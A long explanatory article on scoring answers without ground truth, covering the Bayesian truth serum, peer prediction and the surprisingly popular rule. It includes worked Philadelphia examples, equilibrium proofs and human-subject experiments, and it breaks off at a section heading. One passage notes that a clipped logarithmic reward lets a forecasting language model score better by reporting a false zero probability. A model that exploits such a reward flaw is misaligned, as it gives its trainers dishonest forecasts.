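# The Surprisingly Popular Answer and the Bayesian Truth Serum: Scoring Answers to Questions Nobody Can Check

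## Questions that have no answer key

The Bayesian truth serum scores answers to a multiple-choice question when the scorer doesn't know the right answer. Drazen Prelec introduced it in *Science* in 2004. Each respondent picks an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers that turn out more common than the group predicted score higher. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed the surprisingly popular rule in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*. The rule uses the same comparison to select one answer as the group's verdict, sometimes against the majority.

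The usual ways of rewarding a good answer, such as exams, bets and forecasting tournaments, need somebody to look up the truth eventually. Many questions are unverifiable, meaning that the person scoring the answers has no correct answer to compare them with. Survey researchers routinely face such questions, as do people who train AI systems on problems they can't solve themselves.

### Three kinds of unverifiable question

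Questions with no answer key typically ask about private facts. A survey might ask people whether they have ever overstated their tax deductions. Each respondent has their own correct answer, which nobody else knows. Weaver and Prelec (2013) point out in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* that a scorer who already knew everyone's true answer would have no reason to run the survey.

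Other questions have one answer that is the same for everybody, but the scorer doesn't have access to it. The outcome may be decades away, or it may depend on a policy that no government adopted. A detective reconstructing a crime has only the witnesses to rely on. Lehmann (2024), who reviewed more than 25 scoring methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds a worse case, in which the event itself wipes out the payment. A forecaster who collects a bonus only if the firm survives has an incentive to report zero risk of bankruptcy.

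Sometimes a question has a known answer, but the scorer doesn't know it. Prelec and his co-authors ask the reader to imagine knowing no US geography and having to decide whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) A scorer who can't look up the answer can rely only on the respondents. Such questions are useful for research because experimenters can first evaluate the responses without using the correct answer, then check their results against it.

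Philosophers disagree even about what would settle some philosophical questions. One example is moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. No future observation is expected to settle it, and some philosophers deny that there is any fact to find. The literature on scoring allows for that possibility. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) covers cases where the objective truth is hard to access "or even does not exist".

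A philosophical question is easy to confuse with a private question about what someone believes. Unlike "Is moral realism true?", the question "Do you accept moral realism?" has different true answers for different philosophers. Prelec (2019), in slides titled *"Truth serum" mechanisms for survey research*, separates truth that depends on the person, such as how someone would vote in a referendum, from impersonal truth, such as the best current estimate of warming by 2100. A method that gets every philosopher to report an honest opinion answers only the private question.

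### Honest answers and correct answers

Without an answer key, a researcher has to get people to report what they really think and work out the correct answer from what they report. The MIT laboratory that develops the truth serum describes its users as having no independent way to judge respondents' honesty or ability, and solving one of these problems need not solve the other. Weaver and Prelec compare a low truth serum score to a wrong answer on the SAT, the American college entrance test, which a student may have given sincerely. They also count carelessness as a failure of truthfulness, so an "honest" answer in this literature usually means one that is both sincere and considered.

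McCoy (2018), in the MIT thesis *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, assumes that everybody answers honestly and asks which answer to believe. The obvious choice is the majority's answer, and its traditional defence is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If voters judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority of a large enough group is almost certainly right. McCoy notes that, by the same mathematics, the majority is almost certainly wrong if each voter has a less than even chance. If 101 independent voters each have a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

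Suppose, as in McCoy's example, that doctors lean towards calling tumours malignant, so that 65% of them do so when the tumour is benign and 90% when it is malignant. Most doctors then honestly answer "malignant" in either case, so the patient can't learn from the majority's answer which kind of tumour it is.

The two jobs also conflict. Once respondents know that their reports will decide the group's verdict, some will shade them to help their own side win. Riley (2015) studied decision rules that use people's predictions about one another to choose between two answers. Riley proved that such a rule can't be more accurate than the majority if it must keep the symmetry of majority rule and also keep people honest when each wants to push the decision towards his or her own opinion. The results in favour of these methods mostly assume that respondents care only about their score.

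### Proper scoring rules

When the truth does eventually come out, the honesty problem has a clean solution. A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability forecasts that is highest in expectation when the forecaster reports what he or she believes. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score for weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster couldn't play. (They write scores as penalties, to minimise. The version below is a payment, to maximise.)

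The simplest proper rule to work with is the logarithmic one, which the same review credits to I. J. Good in 1952. The forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability he or she gave to whatever actually happened. Take a forecaster who believes that rain has a 60% chance, and compare an honest report with a boastful report of 90%:

- Report 60%: expected score = 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = −0.673
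- Report 90%: expected score = 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = −0.984

Overstating the chance of rain gains a little if it rains and loses a lot if it doesn't. For a general belief q and report p, the expected score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, so only the honest report maximizes the expected score. Not every sensible-looking score rewards honesty. If the score were the probability placed on the actual outcome, without the logarithm, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 60% would expect 0.52 from reporting 60% and 0.6 from reporting 100%, and would do best by claiming to be certain.

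Prelec, Seung and McCoy used a proper rule of Brier's quadratic type in one of their surveys on state capitals. A respondent who claimed 60% confidence gained 9 points if right and lost 11 if wrong; at 90% the stakes were 24 and 56. Someone who is really 60% sure therefore expects to gain 1 point by saying so and to lose 8 by claiming 90%. (The cash went to the top fifth of scorers, which muddies things a bit, since a long shot can be worth taking when only rank matters.)

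Small changes to a scoring rule can break the property. *AlphaBet* (2026), on language models trained to forecast events, uses the Brier score as the training reward and shows how the logarithmic alternative can reward a false report. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an engineer might treat any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A model that gives an outcome a 1 in 2,000 chance then gets a better expected score by reporting zero.

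All of these rules use the outcome to compute the score. The logarithmic rule, for example, takes the logarithm of the probability the respondent gave to what happened. Lehmann points out that a small chance of checking the outcome is enough, because multiplying every expected score by the same positive constant doesn't change which report is best. A funder could ask about the replicability of ten studies, replicate one, and pay on that one. Lehmann advises using proper scoring whenever the truth is available, since honesty is then the best policy whatever the other respondents do. But the chance of checking someone's private opinion, or whether moral realism is true, is zero, so every report has the same expected score of zero.

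### Paying for agreement

When there is no outcome to check an answer against, the natural substitute is to compare it with other people's answers. In 2004 Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game in which two players see the same picture and score when their labels match. The game became a cheap way to label images.

A problem arises when a player knows something that others don't. In Lehmann's example, the picture shows an Iberian lynx, and the player recognises the species but doubts that the partner will. "Lynx" is the better bet, so the scorer doesn't get the more informative answer. Weaver and Prelec make the same complaint about surveys that reward the most popular reply, because anyone who expects to be in the minority has a reason to lie.

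Agreement is sometimes a reasonable target. Lehmann describes an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues with 1,284 online respondents, some of whom earned more for predicting what a team of proven forecasters would say. These respondents' forecasts were about as accurate as those of people scored on the real outcomes. That makes sense if they thought the expert team was close to the truth, and closer than they were themselves. But this method doesn't reward respondents for using knowledge the experts have missed.

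Waggoner and Chen show in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that such schemes elicit only common knowledge, meaning what everyone knows and knows that the others know. They also show that no method without verification can do essentially better unless one restricts how information is spread among the respondents. The truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule both rely on such restrictions, which are easiest to see in an example.

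### The Philadelphia example

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and each has a vague impression, either "yes" or "no". If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would have the impression "yes". If it were not, 60% still would, because it is a big, famous city in the right state. Before consulting their impressions, respondents think both possibilities equally likely. The numbers are all invented. The 90% and 60% come from an illustration by Prelec and colleagues, and the even odds keep the arithmetic easy.

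A respondent's impression is their signal, the private evidence that leads to an answer. The common prior is the assumption that everyone starts from the same even odds and the same 90% and 60%. Respondents differ only in which signal they received. They know how impressions would be distributed in each case, but not which case is real.

If 100 people live in a world where Philadelphia is the capital and another 100 live in a world where it isn't, 90 people in the first world and 60 in the second have the impression "yes". A respondent with that impression is equally likely to be any of these 150 people, 90 of whom live where Philadelphia is the capital, so the respondent should give "yes" a probability of 90/150, or 0.6. Ten people in the first world and 40 in the second have the impression "no", so they should give "yes" a probability of 10/50, or 0.2. Each group therefore finds its own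 impression the more likely answer, and an honest respondent reports it.

The same reasoning tells each respondent what to expect from the others. A "yes" person thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the "yes" share is 90% and a 0.4 chance that it is 60%. A "no" person weighs the same two shares by 0.2 and 0.8:

- "Yes" person: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%
- "No" person: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%

| | Before any impression | Impression "yes" | Impression "no" |
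|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that Philadelphia is the capital | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Predicted share answering "yes" | 75% | 78% | 66% |

This step assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the true state is fixed, one respondent's signal gives no further information about another's. A "yes" impression then raises the predicted share only because it makes the 90% world more likely. If half the respondents had heard the same wrong answer from the same pub quiz host, their impressions would also be linked by that shared source, and the calculation would be wrong.

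Real people show a gap like the one between 78% and 66%. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment by Ross, Greene and House, who asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Students who were willing tended to give higher estimates of how many others would be. Psychologists called this the false consensus effect and treated it as a bias. Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, because a person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population. The Philadelphia respondents treat their own opinions this way.

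The common prior is harder to believe in. It implies that everyone with the same impression makes the same prediction, but Weaver and Prelec concede that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably. They also doubt that people really hold a belief unaffected by their own opinion. Lehmann adds that respondents in existing surveys have very different priors. The assumption is also odd in theory, because of a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann that Aaronson discusses in *The Complexity of Agreement*. Under that theorem, honest, rational people with a common prior can't go on disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge, so the Philadelphia respondents can hold probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 only because they haven't told each other their opinions.

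Paying for agreement fails under these predictions. Suppose each respondent earns a dollar for matching the answer of another respondent chosen at random. If everyone else is honest, a "no" person expects 34 cents from answering honestly and 66 cents from saying "yes". In an equilibrium, no respondent expects to gain by changing their own report while the others keep theirs, so honesty is not an equilibrium here. Everyone saying "yes" regardless of what they believe is an equilibrium, and it pays each respondent the full dollar, but the scorer learns nothing about Pennsylvania.

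The scorer wants a truthful equilibrium, in which no respondent expects to gain by lying while the others tell the truth. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which gave the peer prediction family its name, shows how to get one by applying the proper scoring rule to a forecast of someone else's answer. The scorer treats "no" as a forecast that another respondent will say "yes" with probability 66%, and "yes" as a forecast of 78%, then checks the forecast against that respondent's actual answer. Someone whose true answer is "no" believes the probability is 66%, so saying "no" gives them the best expected score. But the scorer has to know the 90%, the 60% and the even odds in advance, and people running real surveys rarely do.

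## The Bayesian truth serum

Peer prediction requires the scorer to calculate each respondent's forecast from a known prior. Under Prelec's rule, respondents supply their own forecasts, so the scorer needs only the list of possible answers. Each respondent answers the multiple-choice question and forecasts the percentage of all respondents who will choose each answer. A Philadelphia respondent might answer "no" and forecast 66% "yes" and 34% "no".

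### The two scores

For each answer, the scorer calculates the share of respondents who actually gave it and the geometric mean of everybody's forecasts for it. (To get a geometric mean, average the logarithms of the numbers and then undo the logarithm.) A respondent's information score depends only on the answer they gave:

- Information score = ln(actual share of the answer ÷ geometric mean of the forecasts for it)

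The information score is positive when an answer is more common than people forecast and negative when it is less common. Everyone who gives the same answer gets the same score. An answer twice as common as forecast scores ln 2, or about 0.69.

The prediction score depends on the respondent's own forecast, and adds up one term for each possible answer:

- Prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(own forecast ÷ actual share)

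This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, with each respondent's answer in place of the rain and the forecaster's score averaged over all the answers. Dividing by the actual share only shifts the scale, so that a perfect forecast scores zero and every other forecast scores less.

The respondent's total is the information score plus α times the prediction score, where the scorer can choose any positive α. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the scoring is zero-sum when α = 1, meaning the scores add up to zero for every possible set of reports, including dishonest ones. Averaged over the whole group, the information score is the sum over answers of share × (ln share − ln geometric mean forecast). The average prediction score is the same sum with the sign reversed, because averaging everyone's ln forecast gives the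 ln of the geometric mean. So the average total is always (1 − α) times the average information score, which is zero when α = 1.

In a zero-sum game some people finish below zero, and they may not want to play. Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, suggest paying a fixed fee plus an amount that depends on the score.

### Scoring the Philadelphia example

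In the real world Philadelphia is not the capital, so with the invented figures 60% of people have the impression "yes" and 40% have the impression "no". If everyone is honest, the "yes" people forecast a 22% share for "no" and the "no" people forecast 34%. The geometric mean weights these forecasts by how many people made them:

- ln(geometric mean) = 0.6 × ln 0.22 + 0.4 × ln 0.34 = −1.340, so the geometric mean is 26.2%
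- Information score for "no" = ln(0.40 ÷ 0.262) = +0.42

| Philadelphia is not the capital | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 60% | 40% |
| Geometric mean of forecasts | 73.0% | 26.2% |
| Information score | −0.20 | +0.42 |
| Prediction score of people giving this answer | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| Total with α = 1 | −0.28 | +0.42 |

The correct answer earns more here, even though most people got the question wrong. People who answered "no" also forecast better, since 34% is closer to 40% than 22% is. Out of every 100 respondents, 40 gain 0.416 points each and 60 lose 0.277 each, so the total gains and total losses are both 16.6 points.

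If Philadelphia had been the capital, 90% would have answered "yes" and 10% "no", compared with geometric means of the predicted shares of 76.7% and 23.0%. The information scores would then have been +0.16 for "yes" and −0.83 for "no".

### Why the average is geometric

Because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, an information score is the average, over all respondents, of ln(actual share ÷ that respondent's forecast). Each term compares the actual share with one person's forecast.

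In *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues build the whole rule from such comparisons, which they describe as duels. In each duel, a challenger gives points to an opponent. The number of points is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual share of the opponent's answer and the challenger's forecast for it. If 40% of respondents answer "no", a "yes" challenger who forecast only 22% gives a "no" opponent ln(0.40 ÷ 0.22), or 0.60 points. If the challenger's forecast was too high, the opponent gives points to the challenger instead. Everyone duels with everyone in both roles, and the scorer divides each person's points by the number of respondents. A respondent's net points as an opponent are their information score, and their net points as a challenger are their prediction score. All the scores sum to zero because every point one person gains comes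 from another.

Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would raise the combined forecast for "no" from 26.2% to 26.8%, which barely changes the information score (+0.40 instead of +0.42). But with α = 1, the scores would no longer sum to zero, and the group would lose about 0.011 points per person. The proof that honesty is the best strategy also relies on the geometric mean, because its logarithm splits into a separate term for each person.

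A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, which is a serious weakness in practice. If someone forecasts 0% for an answer that others give, that person's prediction score is minus infinity, and the people who gave the answer get plus infinity. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, list the unbounded losses from forecasts of 0% or 100% among the rule's defects. A scorer can forbid extreme forecasts, but then anyone who really holds an extreme belief can't report it entirely honestly.

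### What respondents expect to earn

Respondents have to answer before they know the shares. A "no" person thinks there is a 20% chance that Philadelphia is the capital, so the expected information score for answering "no" is 0.2 × (−0.83) + 0.8 × 0.42 = +0.17. The other three cases work the same way:

| Impression | Expected score for answering "yes" | Expected score for answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
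| "Yes" | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| "No" | −0.12 | +0.17 |

Both kinds of respondent do best by answering honestly. Paying for agreement gave the "no" person a reason to lie, but here lying would lower their score by 0.29 points. The "yes" person's honest score is tiny, but they would score 0.35 points lower by lying.

Someone who answers "no" can expect to be in the minority and still expect their answer to be surprisingly common, because their own impression is evidence about everyone else's. That evidence has raised their forecast for "no" from 25% to 34%. They also know that most other people lack this evidence, since most people lean "yes" and will forecast 22% for "no". Taking both groups together, they expect the average forecast for "no" to be about 26%, well below the 34% of people they expect to give that answer.

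The "yes" person reasons in the same way, expecting 78% of people to answer "yes" but the average forecast to be about 75%. So each person expects the rest of the group to underestimate how many people share his or her answer and overestimate how many give the other one.

These are expected information scores and don't include the forecasting losses. With α = 1, someone who honestly answers "yes" expects a total score of about −0.04, and someone who honestly answers "no" expects about +0.13. People with the more common impression therefore expect a small loss, which is one reason for the fixed fee.

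### Why honesty is an equilibrium

With three or more answers, the intuition above is not quite enough, because a respondent might expect the group to underestimate several of them. Honesty is optimal only if the respondent's own answer has the highest expected score. The proof below follows *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016). Suppose everyone else is honest, and consider one respondent whose true impression is t.

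1. Separate the two reports. In a very large population, one person's reports don't noticeably change the actual shares or the average forecasts. The respondent's answer then affects only the information score, and their forecast affects only the prediction score. They can optimise each one separately, so the value of α makes no difference.

2. Choose the forecast. The prediction score is a logarithmic scoring rule, and the best report under such a rule is the honest one. A "no" person should forecast 34% for "no".

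3. Write the information score as an average over other people. For an answer k, each comparison contributes ln(actual share of k ÷ the other person's forecast for k). Since the others are honest, the actual share is the probability of impression k in the true state, P(k | state). Someone with impression s, starting from the same prior, forecasts P(k | s). So the respondent wants the k with the highest expected value of ln[P(k | state) ÷ P(k | s)].

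4. Turn the ratio around. By conditional independence, s gives no further information about k once the state is fixed, so P(k | state) equals P(k | state, s). Bayes' rule then gives P(k | state, s) ÷ P(k | s) = P(state | k, s) ÷ P(state | s).

5. Use the scoring rule again. The denominator P(state | s) doesn't depend on what the respondent answers. The numerator is the probability of the true state according to somebody who knew both impressions, k and s. Choosing an answer k is therefore the same as choosing one of these forecasts and submitting it to the logarithmic rule. The respondent's real impression is t, so the forecast that matches their beliefs is the one with k = t. That is the honest answer.

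In the last step, the information score treats the respondent's ticked box as a probability forecast about the state of the world.

We can check this with the running example. A "yes" person gives a probability of 40% to Philadelphia not being the capital. If they also learned of one "no" impression, they would raise it to 73%. (Out of 100 pairs of people, 9 would have those two impressions in that order if Philadelphia were the capital and 24 if it weren't, and 24/33 is 73%.) The gain is ln(0.727 ÷ 0.4), or 0.60. A "no" person starts at 80%, and a further "no" would take them to 94%, for a gain of 0.16. Since 60% of the others are "yes" people and 40% are "no" people, the average gain is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.42, which is the information score for "no" in the table. So the score measures how much a respondent's claimed impression would have helped the others predict the state. A claimed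 "yes" would have made their predictions worse, by 0.20 on average.

### What happens without the assumptions

Steps 1 and 3 both need a large population. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with only three respondents in which someone can expect a higher score by lying. There is a 70% chance of a state in which 80% of people get a "high" signal, and a 30% chance of a state in which only 10% do. Someone with a "high" signal expects a total score of about −0.45 if they answer honestly, but about +0.30 if they answer "low" and keep the honest forecast.

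This happens because the "actual share" of "high" answers in each comparison comes from one other person's answer, plus one artificial "high" and one artificial "low" added to avoid zeros. The share can therefore only be 1/3 or 2/3. If that other person is honest and has a "high" signal, the share is 67% and their forecast is 76%. If they are honest and have a "low" signal, the share is 33% and their forecast is 34%. The share is below the forecast in both cases, so the answer "high" can never be surprisingly common.

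Honesty is again the best strategy once the group is big enough, but the number needed depends on the prior, which the scorer doesn't know. Cvitanić and colleagues also prove that, with a finite group, no zero-sum scores that depend on respondents' probabilities for the actual state can make honesty strictly best under every prior. Researchers have designed other rules for small groups, but these give up some of the original's properties.

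Step 3 also needs the common prior, because the respondent must predict other people's forecasts. Suppose a "no" person accepts the usual figures but thinks the other respondents will all forecast 40% for "no". This person expects a "no" share of 34%, so they think the group will overestimate how common their answer is. Their expected information score is −0.28 for "no" and +0.08 for "yes", so they do better by lying, even though their view of Pennsylvania hasn't changed.

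Step 4 assumes conditional independence and that every impression is an ordinary draw from the same population. A person who knows they are unusual violates the second assumption. For example, a question might ask whether respondents like a dish that either 90% or 60% of people like, the same percentages as before. A respondent who knows their tastes are eccentric learns nothing from them about anyone else's, so they still consider the two percentages equally likely. Whether or not they like the dish, they expect a score of −0.02 from answering "yes" and −0.20 from answering "no". Their best policy is therefore always to say "yes", even though the method is meant to encourage people in the minority to speak up.

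Shared sources of information are a subtler problem. Suppose again that half the respondents got their impression from the same pub quiz host. If nobody can tell who heard the host, the respondents are still interchangeable, and Cvitanić and colleagues can use a theorem of Bruno de Finetti. It implies that in an infinite interchangeable population, impressions are independent once the actual distribution of impressions is fixed. The proof of honesty therefore still holds if "the state" means that distribution. But the state is then the share of people who think Philadelphia is the capital, which the quiz host influenced, rather than whether it is the capital.

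People with different impressions must also make different forecasts, a condition that Kong and Schoenebeck list separately. If everyone already knew that exactly 60% of people lean "yes", everyone would forecast 60% and both answers would score zero, so nobody would have a reason either to be honest or to lie.

### Other equilibria

The proof shows that honesty is a best response to honesty. It leaves open whether the group might settle on something else.

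One possibility is that everybody answers "yes" regardless of their impression and forecasts 100% "yes". This arrangement pays best when the scorer rewards agreement. Under the truth serum, the actual share equals the forecast, the logarithm of 1 is zero, and everyone scores zero. The same happens if all the respondents flip coins and forecast 50%. These are equilibria, but flimsy ones, as a respondent who leaves them loses nothing by choosing a different answer. (For the unanimous case this relies on a convention that an answer nobody gives and nobody forecasts scores zero.)

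Kong and Schoenebeck explain why such arrangements can't beat honesty on the information score. When everyone is honest, the expected information score equals the mutual information, which here is the average improvement in log-score forecasts of the state from learning one respondent's impression when the forecaster already knows another's. For Philadelphia it is 0.056, the average of the "yes" people's 0.02 and the "no" people's 0.17, weighted by how common each impression is. A respondent who ignores, blurs or randomises an impression can only reduce the information in it, so no equilibrium has a higher average information score than the honest one.

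With α = 1, the average total payment is zero in every equilibrium, so an honest group earns no more than a group that always says "yes". To make honesty more profitable for the group, the scorer has to give the prediction score less weight. With α = 0.5, an honest Philadelphia group would average 0.028 points per person, while a unanimous group would still average zero. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* notes that, even then, Prelec's theorem establishes only that honesty pays at least as much as the alternatives.

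If all respondents reverse their answers and forecasts, they always score exactly as well as if they were all honest. Everybody with the impression "yes" answers "no", everybody with the impression "no" answers "yes", and they all swap their forecasts to match. Every share and every forecast moves to the other label, so the scores stay the same. If Philadelphia isn't the capital, 40% of the group now answers "yes" against a geometric mean forecast of 26.2%, and these people still score +0.42. A respondent who tells the truth in this group does worse, for the same reason that a liar does worse in an honest group.

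This isn't a quirk of Prelec's formula. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no rule of this type can always pay honesty strictly more than swapping, if the scorer knows nothing about the prior. To see why, take a world A and its mirror image B, in which the two impressions have traded probabilities. A group that swaps its answers in A sends in exactly the same reports as an honest group in B, so the scorer must pay the two groups the same. Now suppose honesty paid strictly more than swapping in both worlds. Then:

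- honest in A earns more than swapped in A, which earns the same as honest in B
- honest in B earns more than swapped in B, which earns the same as honest in A

Honesty in A would have to earn more than itself, which is impossible.

Designers of ordinary surveys probably don't need to worry much about swapping. It requires thousands of people to agree that "yes" means "no", and anyone who doesn't know about the agreement loses points. A group can't easily drift into it either. Mytsyk and colleagues observe that any mixture of truth-telling and swapping makes the answers less informative, so a group moving from one to the other would have to pass through arrangements with lower information scores.

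Cvitanić and colleagues also show that the honest and relabelled equilibria are the only strict ones in the zero-sum version, meaning the only ones in which anyone who deviates scores lower. If people with different impressions gave the same answer, there would be at least one possible answer that nobody chose. In a zero-sum game, somebody must be scoring zero or less. That person could switch to the unused answer and score zero, so keeping their original answer isn't strictly better. In his slides, Prelec describes truth-telling as the unique strict equilibrium "modulo permutations", where a permutation is a relabelling of the answers.

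### Scores and the probability of the true state

Prelec's 2004 paper also states a theorem that Cvitanić and colleagues later proved in detail. When everyone is honest and α = 1, each respondent's total score equals a constant shared by all respondents plus the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the true state, even though they were never asked for that probability.

A "no" person gives probability 0.8 to Philadelphia not being the capital, and a "yes" person gives it 0.4. The difference between the logarithms of these probabilities is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.4), or 0.693, which equals the difference between their total scores of +0.416 and −0.277.

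The derivation uses Bayes' rule twice. Leaving out terms that are the same for everyone, the total for someone with impression k is:

- ln P(k | state) + the average of ln[P(s | k) ÷ P(k | s)] over other people's impressions s

The first term and the P(k | s) come from the information score, and the P(s | k) comes from the prediction score. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the average equals P(s) ÷ P(k). The P(s) part is the same for everybody, which leaves ln[P(k | state) ÷ P(k)]. This compares the actual frequency of an impression with its frequency under the prior. "No" has an actual share of 40% against a prior expectation of 25%, a ratio of 1.6, and "Yes" has 60% against 75%, a ratio of 0.8. By Bayes' rule, these ratios also equal P(state | k) ÷ P(state), which is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 for "No" and 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8 for "Yes". The scorer in effect compares the share of "No" with the prior 25%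 without knowing the prior.

So the scores rank respondents by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be the case. Cvitanić and colleagues prove that if a rule makes honesty strictly best, and its payments to honest respondents depend on their probabilities for the actual state, then people who gave that state a higher probability must score higher. To see why with two states and two kinds of respondent, suppose Alice gives state 1 a higher probability than Bob does, but Bob's reports earn more in state 1. For Alice to prefer her own reports, they must earn more in state 2. But Bob thinks state 2 is likelier than she does, so he would want to copy her instead of reporting honestly. Cvitanić and colleagues also show that with at least three states and some further technical conditions, the payments in a zero-sum rule must be logarithmic, as they are in Prelec's.

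In the theorem, "the true state" is the actual distribution of impressions in the population. The scores can therefore identify experts without an answer key, but only sometimes. Prelec notes that they rank people by the probability they give to the correct answer only if that distribution contains enough information to settle what the correct answer is. In the Philadelphia example it does, because a 60% "yes" share can occur only if Philadelphia isn't the capital. Cvitanić and colleagues describe a doubtful case, a survey asking economists whether inflation will exceed some level. Those who are best at estimating how many colleagues will predict high inflation need not be the best at predicting inflation. They also warn that the score reflects expertise on only one question, and that a high scorer may just have had a lucky signal.

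### Honest answers can be false

The equilibrium theorem concerns what respondents believe, so it also holds for questions with no correct answer, such as which ice cream flavour they like best. In the Philadelphia example, 60% of respondents follow their incentives and report what they think, but their answer is wrong. They lose points for it, but that depends on the prior correctly describing how respondents form their impressions.

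Suppose a popular film has wrongly convinced an extra 30% of the public that Philadelphia is the capital, and nobody has taken this into account in their forecasts. The "yes" share is now 90%, but the forecasts are still 78% and 66%. The scorer uses only these reports, which are identical to those from a world in which Philadelphia really is the capital. So the false answer gets an information score of +0.16 and the true one gets −0.83.

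## The truth serum with real respondents

Testing whether the truth serum makes people more honest is hard because it is meant for questions where nobody can tell an honest answer from a lie. Researchers have mostly got round this by choosing questions where lies show up in the group's totals, even if they can't tell who lied.

### Claiming to recognise things that don't exist

Weaver and Prelec gave people lists of names and terms and asked which ones they recognised. A third of the items were foils, meaning that the researchers had made them up, such as the film *School for Dogs*. (One supposed invention, "capacitance", is a real term in physics.)

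In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses said whether they recognised each item and predicted how many others would claim to. The truth serum group heard that an MIT professor had invented a scoring method that rewards honesty, that *Science* had published it, and that the top third of scorers would get $25. In the control group, a random third got $25. Some people in each group also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. A second experiment, with 117 students, raised this payment to 25 cents. People also earned money in proportion to their information scores and saw after each item what their answer had earned.

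| Share of invented items people claimed to recognise | Control | Truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no bribe | 20% | 14% |
| Experiment 1, 10 cents per claim | 42% | 14% |
| Experiment 2, no bribe | 24% | 13% |
| Experiment 2, 25 cents per claim | 55% | 16% |

Without the bribe, people in the truth serum groups recognised 57% and 54% of the real items in the two experiments, against 58% in both control groups, so they weren't just saying no to everything.

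The scores also worked as intended, although the formula uses no information about which items are fake. In the first experiment, among people who had the truth serum and no bribe, the average information score was −0.99 for claiming to know an invented item and +0.34 for not claiming to. But when Weaver and Prelec calculated scores for the people who had the bribe and no truth serum, claiming an invented item scored higher, at +0.23 against +0.08. Those people lied more often than they expected one another to, so lying was surprisingly common. The score penalises lies only if most other people are telling the truth, which the equilibrium theorem assumes.

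An incentive for honesty can't do much about sincere mistakes, and some invented items fooled people in every condition. Over half of the truth serum group in the second experiment claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", presumably because they were thinking of "interjection".

Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth. All 70 participants received a bribe of 15 cents for each item they claimed to recognise. Those who had signed the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, compared with 21% in the truth serum group.

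### Misconduct, coins and dice

Prelec and two colleagues tried the method on a more sensitive subject in 2012. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities to ask whether they had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't pay individuals for their scores. Instead they told one group that more truthful answers would mean a larger donation to a charity of the respondent's choice. The control group heard only that there would be a donation.

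| Practice | Admitted, control | Admitted, truth serum |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions rose most, in relative terms, for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, which is where one would expect the most lying. But only the second and third differences in the table remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten practices at once. The result also relies on the assumption that more confessions mean more honesty, which is reasonable here because few people would falsely confess to faking data.

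The largest tests took place on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), asked people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50% tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%. The 1,822 people who were told that an algorithm would assess their honesty, and that the top third would get a 50-cent bonus, reported 47%. A second experiment paid more for higher dice rolls, and there too the truth serum groups reported a more even spread.

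In theory, however, the truth serum gives nobody a reason to report a coin flip honestly, because someone who throws heads learns nothing about anyone else's coin. If everybody is honest, everybody should forecast 50% and both answers should score about zero, which leaves the cent paid for reporting heads as the only incentive. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than the incentive in Prelec's proof, most likely the message about the algorithm.

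Frank and his co-authors also ran a pricing experiment, in which people chose a fee from 10 cents to a dollar for taking a quiz on state capitals. Fewer people in the truth serum groups asked for the full dollar. Nobody knows what the distribution of honest fees would look like, so this shows only that the method changed the answers.

### Philosophical survey questions

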